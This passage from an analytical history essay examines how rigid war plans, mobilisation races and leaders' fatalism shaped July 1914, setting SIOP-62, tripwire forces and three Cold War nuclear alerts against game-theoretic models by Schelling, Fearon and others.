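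### The first American nuclear war plan

A rigid war plan is not enough to start a war. In 1961 the United States adopted its first integrated plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. The historian David Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan" (quoted in William Burr, *The Creation of SIOP-62*, 2004), but no nuclear war followed.

President Kennedy received a briefing on the plan in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the text of that briefing, lists 14 options. The options differed in how long forces had to prepare but hardly at all in what they would do. With 15 minutes' warning, the president could launch about 1,000 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 nuclear weapons. With 14 hours or more, he could launch 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.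 The full attack covered 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Burr records the Marine Corps commandant's complaint that the plan treated every communist country alike, even one that had stayed out of the war. Planners expected the full attack to kill 285 million people, according to figures Burr takes from the writer Fred Kaplan.

The president could spare most targets in the Soviet satellite states and, in principle, order that no weapon be aimed at a city. The Joint Chiefs advised strongly against doing either. They had designed the plan "for execution as a whole", with the first weapons clearing a path through the air defences for the bombers behind, and could not quickly rework it once the order had gone out. Weapons held back might not survive to be used later. They also argued that only a simple plan would work after a Soviet attack had wrecked communications,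 and that too many options could cause confusion. The same worry shaped the railway timetables of 1914, and it was serious in both cases.

Kennedy's advisers were unhappy with the plan. The White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) warned that the plan predated the Berlin crisis and might not suit it. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer*, sent a few days after the briefing, Kennedy's military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, passed on questions for the general in charge of the bombers. Two of them were of a kind that Bethmann might usefully have asked: whether the president could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered, and what would happen if the bombers took off on a false alarm.

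The next version of the plan offered more choices, though one insider later described them as "five choices for massive retaliation". The basic structure lasted until the late 1970s.

Through all those years and several crises, no president carried out the plan. A single case cannot prove much, and the prospect of hundreds of millions of deaths would restrain most leaders whatever their options. Still, SIOP-62 shows that having few options does not by itself push a government into war. Kennedy could hold back without expecting to lose as a result, so long as enough of his forces could survive an attack to retaliate. The plan largely fixed the size of any war. A president who believed a report of an incoming attack would have had to choose between doing very little and destroying much of two continents.

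### Tripwire forces

Governments sometimes commit themselves to a response in advance in order to prevent a war. A tripwire force is a small body of troops stationed where an attacker would have to fight them, so that an attack on an ally is also an attack on the country that sent them. The American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that they were useful because they could die there, after which their governments could hardly stay out of the war.

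The usual complaint about pre-commitment is that it takes away freedom to choose a response. With a tripwire, the defender gives up some of that freedom on purpose so that the attacker will believe the threat. In the terms of the earlier inequality, this makes starting a war worse for the attacker without giving anyone a new reason to fear a surprise attack, because a few thousand soldiers in a known location cannot invade anybody and gain nothing by moving first.

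Tripwires may not work as well as Schelling hoped. In 2021 the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that small forces often fail to deter, because an attacker who can win quickly may not care about them and the deaths of a few soldiers do not guarantee that their government will fight. Unlike the war plans of 1914, a tripwire puts heavy pressure on a government to respond but lets it decide how, and even whether, to do so. This choice makes the threat less certain, but it also leaves room to stop after a clash neither side intended.

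### Which properties are dangerous

The cases differ on each of the four properties.

| | Options | Need for speed | Secrecy from civilians | Interlock with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | One current deployment, westward | Very high | Chancellor unaware of the Liège attack | Russian mobilisation set it off |
| Russia, 1914 | Full mobilisation or none | High, in its generals' view | Ministers learned late that no partial plan existed | It set off the German plan |
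| SIOP-62 | Variants of one huge attack | High once an attack was on its way | President briefed in advance | A Soviet attack, or warning of one, could set it off |
| Tripwire force | Left open | Low | None | Only an attack sets it off |

War plans seem most dangerous when they interlock, so that one state's precautions set off another's plan, and also depend on speed. A state can then start a war while trying to protect itself, because nobody has time to find out that its precautions were only precautions. A plan triggered by an actual attack is much safer, even if it is brutal and offers no choice, provided the government can tell whether an attack has happened.

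Keeping a war plan secret from political leaders does harm before mobilisation begins. Had Bethmann known in early July about the planned attack on Liège, he might have seen how little time his diplomacy would have once Russia began to mobilise. He might also have gone ahead regardless, given how much risk he had already accepted. But a government cannot correct a plan it does not know about, and Kennedy could question the US nuclear war plan in 1961 only because someone had shown it to him.

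A shortage of options matters most when leaders want to do something limited, as the Russians did on 28 July. They needed a partial mobilisation that the railways could carry out and that left the army able to mobilise fully afterwards, and they needed Germany to recognise it as partial.

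## Mobilisation and the advantage of moving first

In 1914 it was hard to tell a partial mobilisation from a full one, because from outside the first steps looked much the same, with officers returning from leave and railway wagons gathering in the same yards. Each government also thought it would be worse off if its rival got several days ahead. How much this race contributed to the war depends on who ordered what first, and on what the others knew when they responded.

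### From the ultimatum to the British declaration of war

Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia at 6 p.m. on 23 July and allowed 48 hours for a reply. It chose the hour so that President Poincaré, who was visiting the Tsar, would have sailed for home. As 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* explains, the Austrian foreign minister, Count Berchtold, feared that the two men would be more likely to join a war if they could discuss the ultimatum in person. The German government had seen the final text the day before and, according to *The First World War*, doubted that Serbia could accept it.

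On 24 and 25 July the Russian government advised Serbia not to resist an invasion and asked Vienna to extend the deadline. It also approved a partial mobilisation in principle and ordered preparatory measures, which began on 26 July. LibreTexts' *The July Crisis* notes that Russia's leaders stressed that none of this made war unavoidable. But they tried to hide these preparations. A Russian document from November 1912, cited in Marc Trachtenberg's essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy during preparations.

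Serbia answered on 25 July, minutes before the deadline. It accepted most of the demands but would not let Austrian officials take part in its murder inquiry, and Austria broke off relations. Austria now wanted to present Europe with a fait accompli before anyone could mediate. But it could not alert the army corps assigned to fight Serbia until Monday 27 July because, according to *The First World War*, some regional post offices had too few staff on a Sunday.

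Also on 27 July, Germany rejected British foreign secretary Edward Grey's proposal for a four-power conference. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria and find a way to punish Serbia without destroying its sovereignty. At about the same time, he cabled Paris that he would reject any French pressure for moderation.

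The Kaiser read Serbia's reply on the morning of 28 July and decided that it removed every reason for war. He proposed that Austria occupy Belgrade as a guarantee, stop there and negotiate, an idea historians call the "Halt in Belgrade". Austria declared war that morning, before it had heard of the proposal. Bethmann passed it on in the evening, but told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. The plan would also have been hard to carry out, because the Austrian army would not be ready to attack until about 12 August and meant to invade mainly from the west, not through Belgrade. The army could still shell the city, and did so that night. The historian Gordon Martel describes shells exploding in a school, at the Grand Hotel and at cafés and banks.

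German leaders had assumed Russia was bluffing. On 29 July they learned of its partial mobilisation against Austria, and Berchtold wanted Germany and Austria-Hungary to reply with full mobilisation. Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. Grey warned that Britain would probably enter a continental war, but also offered his own version of the halt, in which Austria would take Belgrade, state its terms and accept mediation. That evening the Tsar, who had already agreed to general mobilisation, cancelled it after a telegram from the Kaiser.

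At 3 a.m. on 30 July Bethmann demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. He telegraphed that Germany would not let Vienna drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration". Yet later that day Moltke urged the Austrian chief of staff to mobilise against Russia, so Vienna received opposite advice from Germany's civilian and military leaders. In the afternoon the Tsar gave way to Sazonov and the generals and ordered general mobilisation after all. France urged Russia to claim it was slowing its preparations while continuing them.

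News of the Tsar's order reached Berlin on 31 July. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and Austria-Hungary ordered its own general mobilisation. Grey was now willing to promise that Britain would not side with France and Russia if they refused a reasonable German proposal. Luigi Albertini, who wrote the fullest older history of the crisis, thought this offer might have been decisive six or seven days earlier.

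France and Germany ordered general mobilisation within about an hour of each other on 1 August, and Germany declared war on Russia that evening. It demanded passage through Belgium on 2 August and declared war on France on 3 August. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany the same day. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

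### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked whether fear alone could push two rational enemies into a war that neither wanted. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to shoot first.

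The table gives one state's payoffs in a version of this game. Its rival has the same payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 10 | −20 |
| State strikes | 6 | −5 |

Suppose two states each value peace at 10, a successful surprise attack at 6, a war in which both strike at −5, and being struck while waiting at −20. If the rival waits with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) and striking is worth 6p − 5(1 − p). Waiting is better only if 19p is greater than 15, or p is above about 0.79. A state that prefers peace will therefore strike if it thinks the chance of attack is more than about 21 per cent. If it values being struck while waiting at −40 instead of −20, that threshold falls to about 10 per cent.

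Comparing two mistakes gives the same threshold. Striking a rival that would have waited lowers the state's payoff by 4 (from 10 to 6). Waiting for a rival that strikes lowers it by 15 (from −5 to −20). The state should strike when the odds of an attack exceed 4 to 15, which is a probability of 4 in 19. The inequality in the first section was simpler because it gave a first strike the same value whether or not the enemy was about to attack.

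Schelling found that among calculating players, a small suspicion need not grow until somebody shoots. Suppose each side knows there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a technical fault. Waiting is still worth 7 and striking 4.9, so both wait. Each can work out that the other will wait, so the expected chance of attack stays at 10 per cent. If the chance of such an attack by just one side rises to 25 per cent, its rival does better by striking. The first side can see this and strikes as well. Depending on these chances, a deliberate attack is either certain or ruled out.

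Fear can spiral between two armed men, much as weapons accumulate in Richardson's model of an arms race, but only if each man gets more nervous as the other does. Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 5 per cent plus eight-tenths of the probability he assigns to the other shooting. Both start at 5 per cent, rise to 9, then to about 12, and end up at 25, which is above the 21 per cent at which even a calm man would shoot. If they react only half as strongly to each other, they settle at about 8 per cent and neither needs to shoot.

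Schelling also showed how calm governments could produce the same spiral through their warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of seagulls for one. A government that grows more afraid will retaliate on weaker evidence, which makes a real attack less likely to catch it unprepared but a false alarm more likely to start a war. The other side then has more to fear and usually does the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but such an agreement would be very hard to check because neither can see the other's orders to its officers. Schelling suggested that a state might do better to improve its enemy's warning system at its own expense, or to make its own forces visibly worse at surprise attack.

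The game fits 1914 only loosely. Armies took days to assemble and other governments could watch them do it, so moving first gained them time more than surprise. That time mattered most to Germany, which needed to beat France before Russia was ready. On 28 July Moltke warned in a memorandum that Germany's position was growing worse from day to day. But governments also gave up some of this advantage. According to 1914-1918-online, they cared more about appearing to fight a defensive war than about the military gain from a sudden strike. Bethmann held back German mobilisation so that Russia would order its own first, and Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres from the border. The fear of moving second affected when leaders acted, but they would hardly have let politics hold them back like this if they had thought a day's delay would lose the war.

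### Mobilising to be believed

A government may also mobilise in the hope of avoiding a fight. Its rival does not know how much it cares about the quarrel, and a government can easily make a verbal threat it does not mean. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways of making a threat believable. A government can sink costs by spending resources it will not get back however the crisis ends. Or it can tie its hands by making it painful to back down later, for instance with a public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking.

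Suppose mobilising costs 4. A government that values the prize at only 3 will not mobilise even if it is sure to win, so a rival that sees a government mobilise learns that it values the prize at more than 3. The money is spent whether or not the government fights, so spending it does not make the government more willing to go to war. A public pledge does. The government loses nothing by making the pledge if the rival gives in, but if the penalty for breaking it is 5, the government will fight a war worth −3 rather than back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by making such pledges than by paying to mobilise, although pledges lead to war more often.

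Fearon treated mobilising troops mainly as a sunk cost. In 2005 the political scientist Branislav Slantchev pointed out that mobilising also improves a state's chance of winning a war, which gives its government more reason to fight and its rival less.

Mobilising can provoke an attack when the expected damage from war is low, and force a concession when it is higher. Suppose state A wants a prize worth 10 that B holds, and a war would do damage worth 5 to each of them. Unprepared, A would win 40 per cent of the time. War is then worth −1 to A, and B can ignore the threat. Once A has mobilised, it would win 80 per cent of the time, which makes war worth 3 to A and −3 to B, so B would rather hand over the prize. But while A is still mobilising, B can fight at the old odds. That is worth 1 to B, and giving up the prize is worth 0, so B attacks. If war does damage worth 7 to each side instead,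 fighting at once is worth −1 to B, and B gives way.

Russia's secret preparations in 1914 could not show an enemy how determined it was, but they changed the military balance, and German intelligence noticed them. The partial mobilisation against Austria was public, and it led Bethmann to abandon his assumption that Russia was bluffing and send his 3 a.m. telegram to Vienna. If the Tsar had stopped there for a few more days, the move might now look like a success, though this is speculation and assumes that Vienna would have listened.

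### Did leaders lose control?

Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* that heads of state tried to back away at the last moment but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg has disputed this for decades. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, an article from the winter of 1990–91, he argued that the leaders knew what mobilisation meant. The Russians understood that a general mobilisation would very probably lead to war with Germany, and they ordered it anyway.

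In his 2017 essay, Trachtenberg adds that there was little diplomacy for the generals to interrupt. He finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to how a settlement could give Austria satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereignty. He calls the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut the talks short "largely correct". But in his view, serious talks had begun only because mobilisation made war look likely, so one cannot assume that the diplomacy would have happened without the military measures.

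General Serge Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian army's mobilisation section in 1914, later wrote that the war was "already a decided thing" after the meeting of 24 July. Trachtenberg considers this too extreme. The Tsar cancelled the mobilisation order on 29 July, which is good evidence that Trachtenberg is right.

Two other accounts contradict Trachtenberg's view from opposite directions. Albertini, writing half a century before him, concluded that Sazonov misunderstood what mobilisation would set off, and placed the final responsibility on the German planners whose mobilisation meant war. Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum as the 2017 essay, thinks the argument about who mobilised when is a distraction. He focuses instead on which outcome each government preferred, and believes Germany preferred a continental war.

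Albertini's point holds in a narrower form, which is that leaders could know mobilising was dangerous without knowing how little time it left. Bethmann did not learn of the planned attack on Liège until 31 July at the earliest, so he can hardly have fully understood what German mobilisation involved. Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969) describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk". He backed a local war and accepted the danger of a larger one in the hope of splitting Russia from France, and Russia's general mobilisation was one of the things that defeated him. He chose the gamble freely, but he seems to have misjudged how late he could still call it off.

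### Three nuclear alerts

A government that puts its nuclear forces on alert is doing something like mobilising. It brings crews to their posts, prepares weapons and moves bombers, all of which would also be useful for an attack. None of the three best-known alerts of the Cold War led to fighting between the superpowers, even though mobilising ought to be much more dangerous with missiles, which take minutes, than it was with armies, which took days.

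In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for war. Its commander sent the order uncoded so that the Soviets would hear it. The command kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air at any time. Moscow announced higher readiness for its own forces but never matched the American nuclear alert.

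Kennedy had read Tuchman's account of 1914 that year and did not want anyone to write a similar book about him, which may have helped to make him careful during the Cuban missile crisis. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her timetable theory mistaken but of considerable value during the crisis.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US military alert was less orderly than President Kennedy's handling of the crisis. On 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them. On 27 October an American spy plane strayed over Siberia. The same day, US destroyers dropped small explosive charges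 to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Some crew members said its captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it, though historians dispute how close he came.

The second alert came near the end of the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. On the night of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon that if the Americans would not help enforce a ceasefire, Moscow might have to consider acting alone. Nixon's senior advisers met without him and raised US forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. They also alerted an airborne division and recalled B-52s from Guam. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's discussion, later wrote that the alert puzzled its members. Some wanted to mobilise in reply. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, saw no sense in a war with America over Egypt and Syria, and Brezhnev decided not to respond.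 The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue that the Soviets had no real plan to intervene, in which case there was no intervention for the alert to deter.

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in eastern Europe on alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the secret evidence and concluded that the United States might unknowingly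 have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

Historians still argue about how dangerous the episode was, even though the board's report became public in 2015. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles draws on Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet intelligence knew it was watching an exercise and that Moscow never expected an attack. A year later the State Department released a memorandum in which Perroots reported that some Soviet air units had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. These findings are compatible, because a cautious general may load bombs on aircraft even when his government expects nothing to happen. There is fairly good evidence that the air command was frightened, but little evidence that the Soviet leadership came close to ordering an attack.

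### Why the alerts did not run away

Crises escalate partly because each side could gain by striking first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the term "critical risk" for the perceived likelihood of attack above which a government would rather strike than wait. He argued that the way to raise an enemy's critical risk is to protect one's own retaliatory forces, for example by putting missiles in submarines, without making them much better at attacking first.

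The threshold in the earlier example of a nuclear arms race was 95 per cent because the enemy could still retaliate. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for much the same thing when he wanted forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

Ellsberg's example of what to avoid was a plan to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a surprise attack could destroy most of them. But they would be useful in an American first strike, giving each side a reason to fear the other more. The United States did deploy such missiles in Italy and Turkey, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the ones in Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

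Protected forces cannot fully explain restraint, especially in 1962. The Soviet Union then had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and most needed hours of preparation. An American first strike might have destroyed nearly all of them. Kennedy was apparently restrained by the risk that a few would survive, since even a few warheads could have destroyed American cities. Leaders in 1914 did not face a comparable risk, as none of them expected to lose his capital on the first day.

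An alert also commits a government to less than the German mobilisation did. Bombers can circle for hours and return, and crews can stand by without crossing a frontier, whereas the German plan led directly to the invasion of Belgium. Unlike Russia's call-up of reservists, some alert measures also protect the forces involved. A bomber in the air is much harder to destroy than one parked on a runway, so its owner is under less pressure to strike.

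Governments helped most when they left an alert unanswered. Brezhnev did so in 1973. The American commander in Europe did the same in 1983 on the advice of Perroots, who may not have known how serious the Soviet preparations were. In 1914, Germany believed it could not safely leave Russian mobilisation unanswered for more than a few days. During the Cold War, one side held back each time, so the superpowers never had their nuclear forces on high alert together. The Cold War therefore did not test the case most like 1914, in which each side sees the other preparing and has to decide whether to go first.

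## Believing that war is coming

A government judges a rival's preparations partly by what it already expected. Before 1914, several European leaders voiced fatalism, the belief that war, or a dangerous race, will come whatever one does. But people who talk about a coming war may not believe it is inevitable.

A pessimist thinks war is likely but can still be prevented. Two ministers may both put the chance of war at 80 per cent, but if one thinks a good settlement would cut it to 50 per cent, he has a reason to look for one. The other may be a fatalist, who thinks nothing his government does will change the odds. A government with a preventive motive may think war is avoidable and choose it anyway, because it dislikes the peace it expects once its rival has grown stronger.

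Fatalism also differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people cause an event by acting on their expectation of it. Fatalists can bring on a war this way, but they can also be right for an unrelated reason, for example because an enemy has already decided to attack.

### How the belief makes a crisis worse

Fatalism discourages diplomacy because it makes concessions look pointless. Suppose a government counts a concession as a loss of 5 and a war as a loss of 100. The concession is worth making if it lowers the chance of war by more than five percentage points. A pessimistic minister who expects it to lower the chance by 30 points sees an expected net gain of 25. A fatalist expects no reduction and sees only the loss of 5. He may still negotiate, but mainly to win allies or to make the enemy look like the aggressor.

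Fatalism also makes ambiguous acts look like preparations for attack. Suppose states cancel their officers' leave 80 per cent of the time when they are about to attack and 40 per cent of the time when they are merely nervous. If a rival cancels leave, a government that had put the chance of attack at 10 per cent should raise it to 18 per cent, and one that had put it at 20 per cent should raise it to 33 per cent. In the surprise-attack game described earlier, a state should strike once it puts the chance of attack above about 21 per cent, so the more suspicious government now attacks, though both would have waited before the news. A government certain of war has nothing to learn from such news, and it will tend to treat even a friendly message as a trick.

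In early July 1914 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg heard rumours that Britain and Russia were negotiating a naval agreement and a landing in Pomerania, on Germany's Baltic coast. The British Admiralty publicly denied the rumours. According to Jarausch, Bethmann still regarded the negotiations as "the last link in a chain" around Germany. He had grounds for suspicion, because Britain and Russia had begun naval talks. But he treated the talks as if they had already completed Germany's encirclement, although they had achieved little.

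### What German leaders expected

The best-known evidence of fatalism comes from Berlin in late 1912, when a war in the Balkans had set Austria against Serbia and Russia. Röhl (2014) writes in *War postponed* that the Kaiser came to believe in November that a continental war was imminent. He ordered his ambassadors to find out whether France would join Russia at once and which side Britain would take. The British minister Lord Haldane then warned that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. On 8 December the Kaiser summoned Moltke and the heads of the navy to a meeting that historians call the war council.

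Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, who ran the Kaiser's naval cabinet, described the meeting in his diary. He wrote that Moltke told the others, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better" (translated in *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, German History in Documents and Images). Admiral Tirpitz, the navy secretary, wanted to delay the war by a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could arm faster.

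Moltke expressed both fatalism and a motive for preventive war. But Müller wrote that the meeting had "almost no results" and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. Chancellor Bethmann was not there. According to Trachtenberg's essay in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Bethmann wrote six days later that the armament proposals put to him seemed "entirely unfeasible", and he insisted that the press must not campaign for them. Germany also restrained Austria that winter.

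By 1914 German fears centred on Russia, whose rearmament would peak in about 1917. That spring Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany must wage a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance. In two or three years, he said, its enemies would be so strong that he did not know how to deal with them. Two General Staff studies, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power, reached the Foreign Office the day before an Austrian envoy arrived in July to ask for German support.

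Bethmann was less certain. On 4 June he rejected a preventive strike because it "would topple several thrones". A month later he told his assistant, Kurt Riezler, that the future belonged to Russia, which he called an "increasingly terrifying nightmare". Yet he also hoped that the old Austrian emperor might prefer not to fight, and thought the crisis might split Russia from France if war did not break out. That he still made plans for peace suggests he began the crisis as a pessimist who was prepared to gamble, rather than as a fatalist.

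Bethmann's language became more fatalistic as the gamble failed. On 27 July Riezler wrote that Bethmann saw "a fate stronger than human power" looming over Europe. On 30 July Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that all the governments were peaceable but had lost control. In *Lessons of World War I*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow finds that leaders tend to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of others. Bethmann seems to have exaggerated at least his own constraints. He had already promised Austria support and rejected a conference by then, so this later mood cannot explain those decisions. He also had not quite given up, since he had telegraphed Vienna early on the morning of 30 July to demand a settlement.

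In February 1918 Bethmann conceded to the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He mentioned the constant threat of attack, the growing likelihood that war would become inevitable, and the generals' claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

### How far to trust the record

Much of this evidence reached historians through people with something to defend. Bethmann was looking back during a war that had killed millions. His papers were destroyed in 1945, so historians depend heavily on Riezler, whose diary Jarausch describes as an artistic record of moods and conversations. In 1983 the historian Bernd Sösemann argued that the July 1914 entries, which, unlike the rest of the diary, are on loose sheets, might be a later reworking.

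The official documents have problems too. In the 1920s the German Foreign Office published more than forty volumes of documents to dispute the claim that Germany was guilty of starting the war. According to 1914-1918-online, its editors left out some of the Kaiser's revealing marginal notes and falsified other documents. Other governments also published selectively. Such editing was more likely to hide aggression than fatalism, because governments looked less guilty if the war seemed unavoidable.

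Even accurate records of what people said may not show what they believed. *The topos of inevitable war in Germany in the decade before 1914* (Mommsen, 1981) called inevitable war a topos, a stock theme that people repeat. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, reportedly said in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would profit by starting it soon. The source is a 1935 memoir by the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, who had argued against him. During the July crisis Sukhomlinov again talked tough in official meetings, but privately made sure the foreign minister knew how weak the army was. Trachtenberg infers that the mood in Russian politics made ministers feel they had to sound warlike.

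### A war many people did not expect

*An Improbable War?* (Afflerbach and Stevenson, 2007) brought together historians who questioned whether Europe had been heading for a great war. Afflerbach found that many contemporaries had thought such a war improbable. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) explains that they had good reason to think so because the great powers had settled their crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 peacefully, though they came close to war in 1912.

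The German leaders who met on 5 July 1914 also doubted that a great war was near. General Plessen, the Kaiser's adjutant, wrote in his diary that those present thought Russia would stay out if Austria attacked Serbia. A person can believe that a great war will come some day and still expect the present crisis to pass. This combination may be more dangerous than simple fatalism. Confidence that Russia would stay out made supporting Austria seem safe, and the belief that war would come eventually made misjudging Russia seem less serious.

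Expecting war within a few days is different from expecting it at some point. In early 1913 the British ambassador in Paris reported that many Frenchmen thought war was inevitable within two years and that it might be better to have it soon. Trachtenberg takes such remarks as evidence that the French, like the Germans, were thinking in preventive terms. His critic Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia accepted war in late July 1914 only because they believed, correctly, that Germany was about to start one. If Copeland is right, a change in German policy could have altered that belief.

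### The arithmetic of fighting sooner

A declining state may choose war because a rival cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. A declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2. War costs it c and costs its rival c′. Fighting now is worth p1 − c. If it waits, the two sides will settle later under the threat of war. The rival could then get 1 − p2 − c′ by fighting and will not accept less, so the most the declining state can hope to keep is p2 + c′. Fighting now is better than even this settlement when

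p1 − p2 > c + c′.

The condition applies to a single choice between fighting now and accepting whatever settlement comes later, with no compensation today for the loss of power.

Suppose war costs each side 0.05. If the state's chance of winning will drop from 0.6 to 0.4, fighting now is worth 0.55 and the best later settlement is worth 0.45, so the condition favours war. If the chance will drop only to 0.55, the best later settlement is worth 0.60, so the condition does not favour war. A deal is then possible but not certain, because the rival, once stronger, might offer as little as 0.50. Even with the larger drop, the rival could prevent war by handing over something worth more than 0.10 today.

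A government that is sure of a later war expects to bear the costs of fighting either way, so they cancel out of this comparison. It compares p1 − c with p2 − c, and does better to fight now whenever p1 is larger than p2. With the drop from 0.6 to 0.55, it would fight now for a payoff of 0.55 rather than later for 0.50. It might have kept the peace if it had believed that a settlement was possible.

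Moltke had pressed for war for years, yet on 28 July he wrote that it would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe". The historian Stig Förster thinks this combination looks crazy, though fatalism may explain it. Destruction on that scale should rule out a preventive war unless a country's survival is at stake. But if Moltke thought Europe would suffer it anyway, he only had to judge when Germany's chances were best.

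### Did Germany simply choose war?

The German historian Fritz Fischer, in books published in 1961 and 1969, argued that Germany wanted war, that its leaders decided in favour of war with France and Russia at the December 1912 meeting, and that they used the Sarajevo murder as the occasion. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent. In his view, they neither lost control of events nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. On either account, their talk of inevitable war was mostly a cover for their decision to fight.

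Van Evera sorts the arguments about German responsibility by which outcomes each scholar thinks Germany preferred. Jarausch thinks Germany most wanted Austria to crush Serbia, but preferred the existing peace to a continental war. Imanuel Geiss, a follower of Fischer, agrees that crushing Serbia was Germany's first choice, but thinks it preferred a continental war to the existing peace. Copeland thinks Germany most wanted a continental war fought with Austrian support.

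Copeland's main evidence is a change in German behaviour. Germany held Austria back in the winter of 1912–13 but urged it forward in July 1914. It then declared war on Russia on 1 August, while a settlement was still possible and weeks before it expected to fight Russia. The declaration is weaker evidence than it looks, because Germany's war plan in the west required an early start whatever its leaders wanted. The change towards Austria is stronger evidence, though Bethmann's fear of losing Germany's last important ally could also explain it.

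Fischer claimed that Jagow wrote in a letter of 18 July 1914 that a struggle between Teuton and Slav "was bound to come". Trachtenberg checked the letter and found no mention of such a struggle. Jagow had written only that Slavic feeling in Russia was becoming more hostile to Germany. He did expect Russia to be ready to fight in a few years, but concluded from this that it would want to avoid war for the time being. On this reading, Fischer himself added the idea that the struggle was inevitable. Nearly all historians have abandoned the claim that Germany decided on war in December 1912, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having made it.

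Stephen Schuker, another historian in the forum, thinks Trachtenberg greatly exaggerates these faults and that most of Fischer's readings are sound. He adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. This is a strong argument that their fear was poorly founded, but it does not show that they were pretending to be afraid.

How leaders act when peace becomes possible is a better test of whether they wanted war or only expected it. The Kaiser dropped the case for war when he read Serbia's reply, which is hard to reconcile with Copeland's ranking. Bethmann weakened the Kaiser's peace proposal when he passed it on, but pressed Vienna to negotiate once he realised that Russia and probably Britain would fight. Jarausch's idea of a calculated risk fits this behaviour best. On 30 July, when peace was still possible, Moltke urged Austria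 to mobilise against Russia. He seems to have sincerely believed that war was inevitable and also to have wanted it soon, so his belief does not excuse what he did.

The French historian Pierre Renouvin reached a similar conclusion between the world wars. He held that the German and Austrian leaders' willingness to risk war, and the German leaders' belief that it was inevitable, did more to cause the First World War than Russia's mobilisation did.

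### The war that never came

Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against testing a theory on the same case that inspired it. Ideas about fatalism draw heavily on 1914, so they need to be tested on other cases. After 1945, many people expected a war between the United States and the Soviet Union that never happened.

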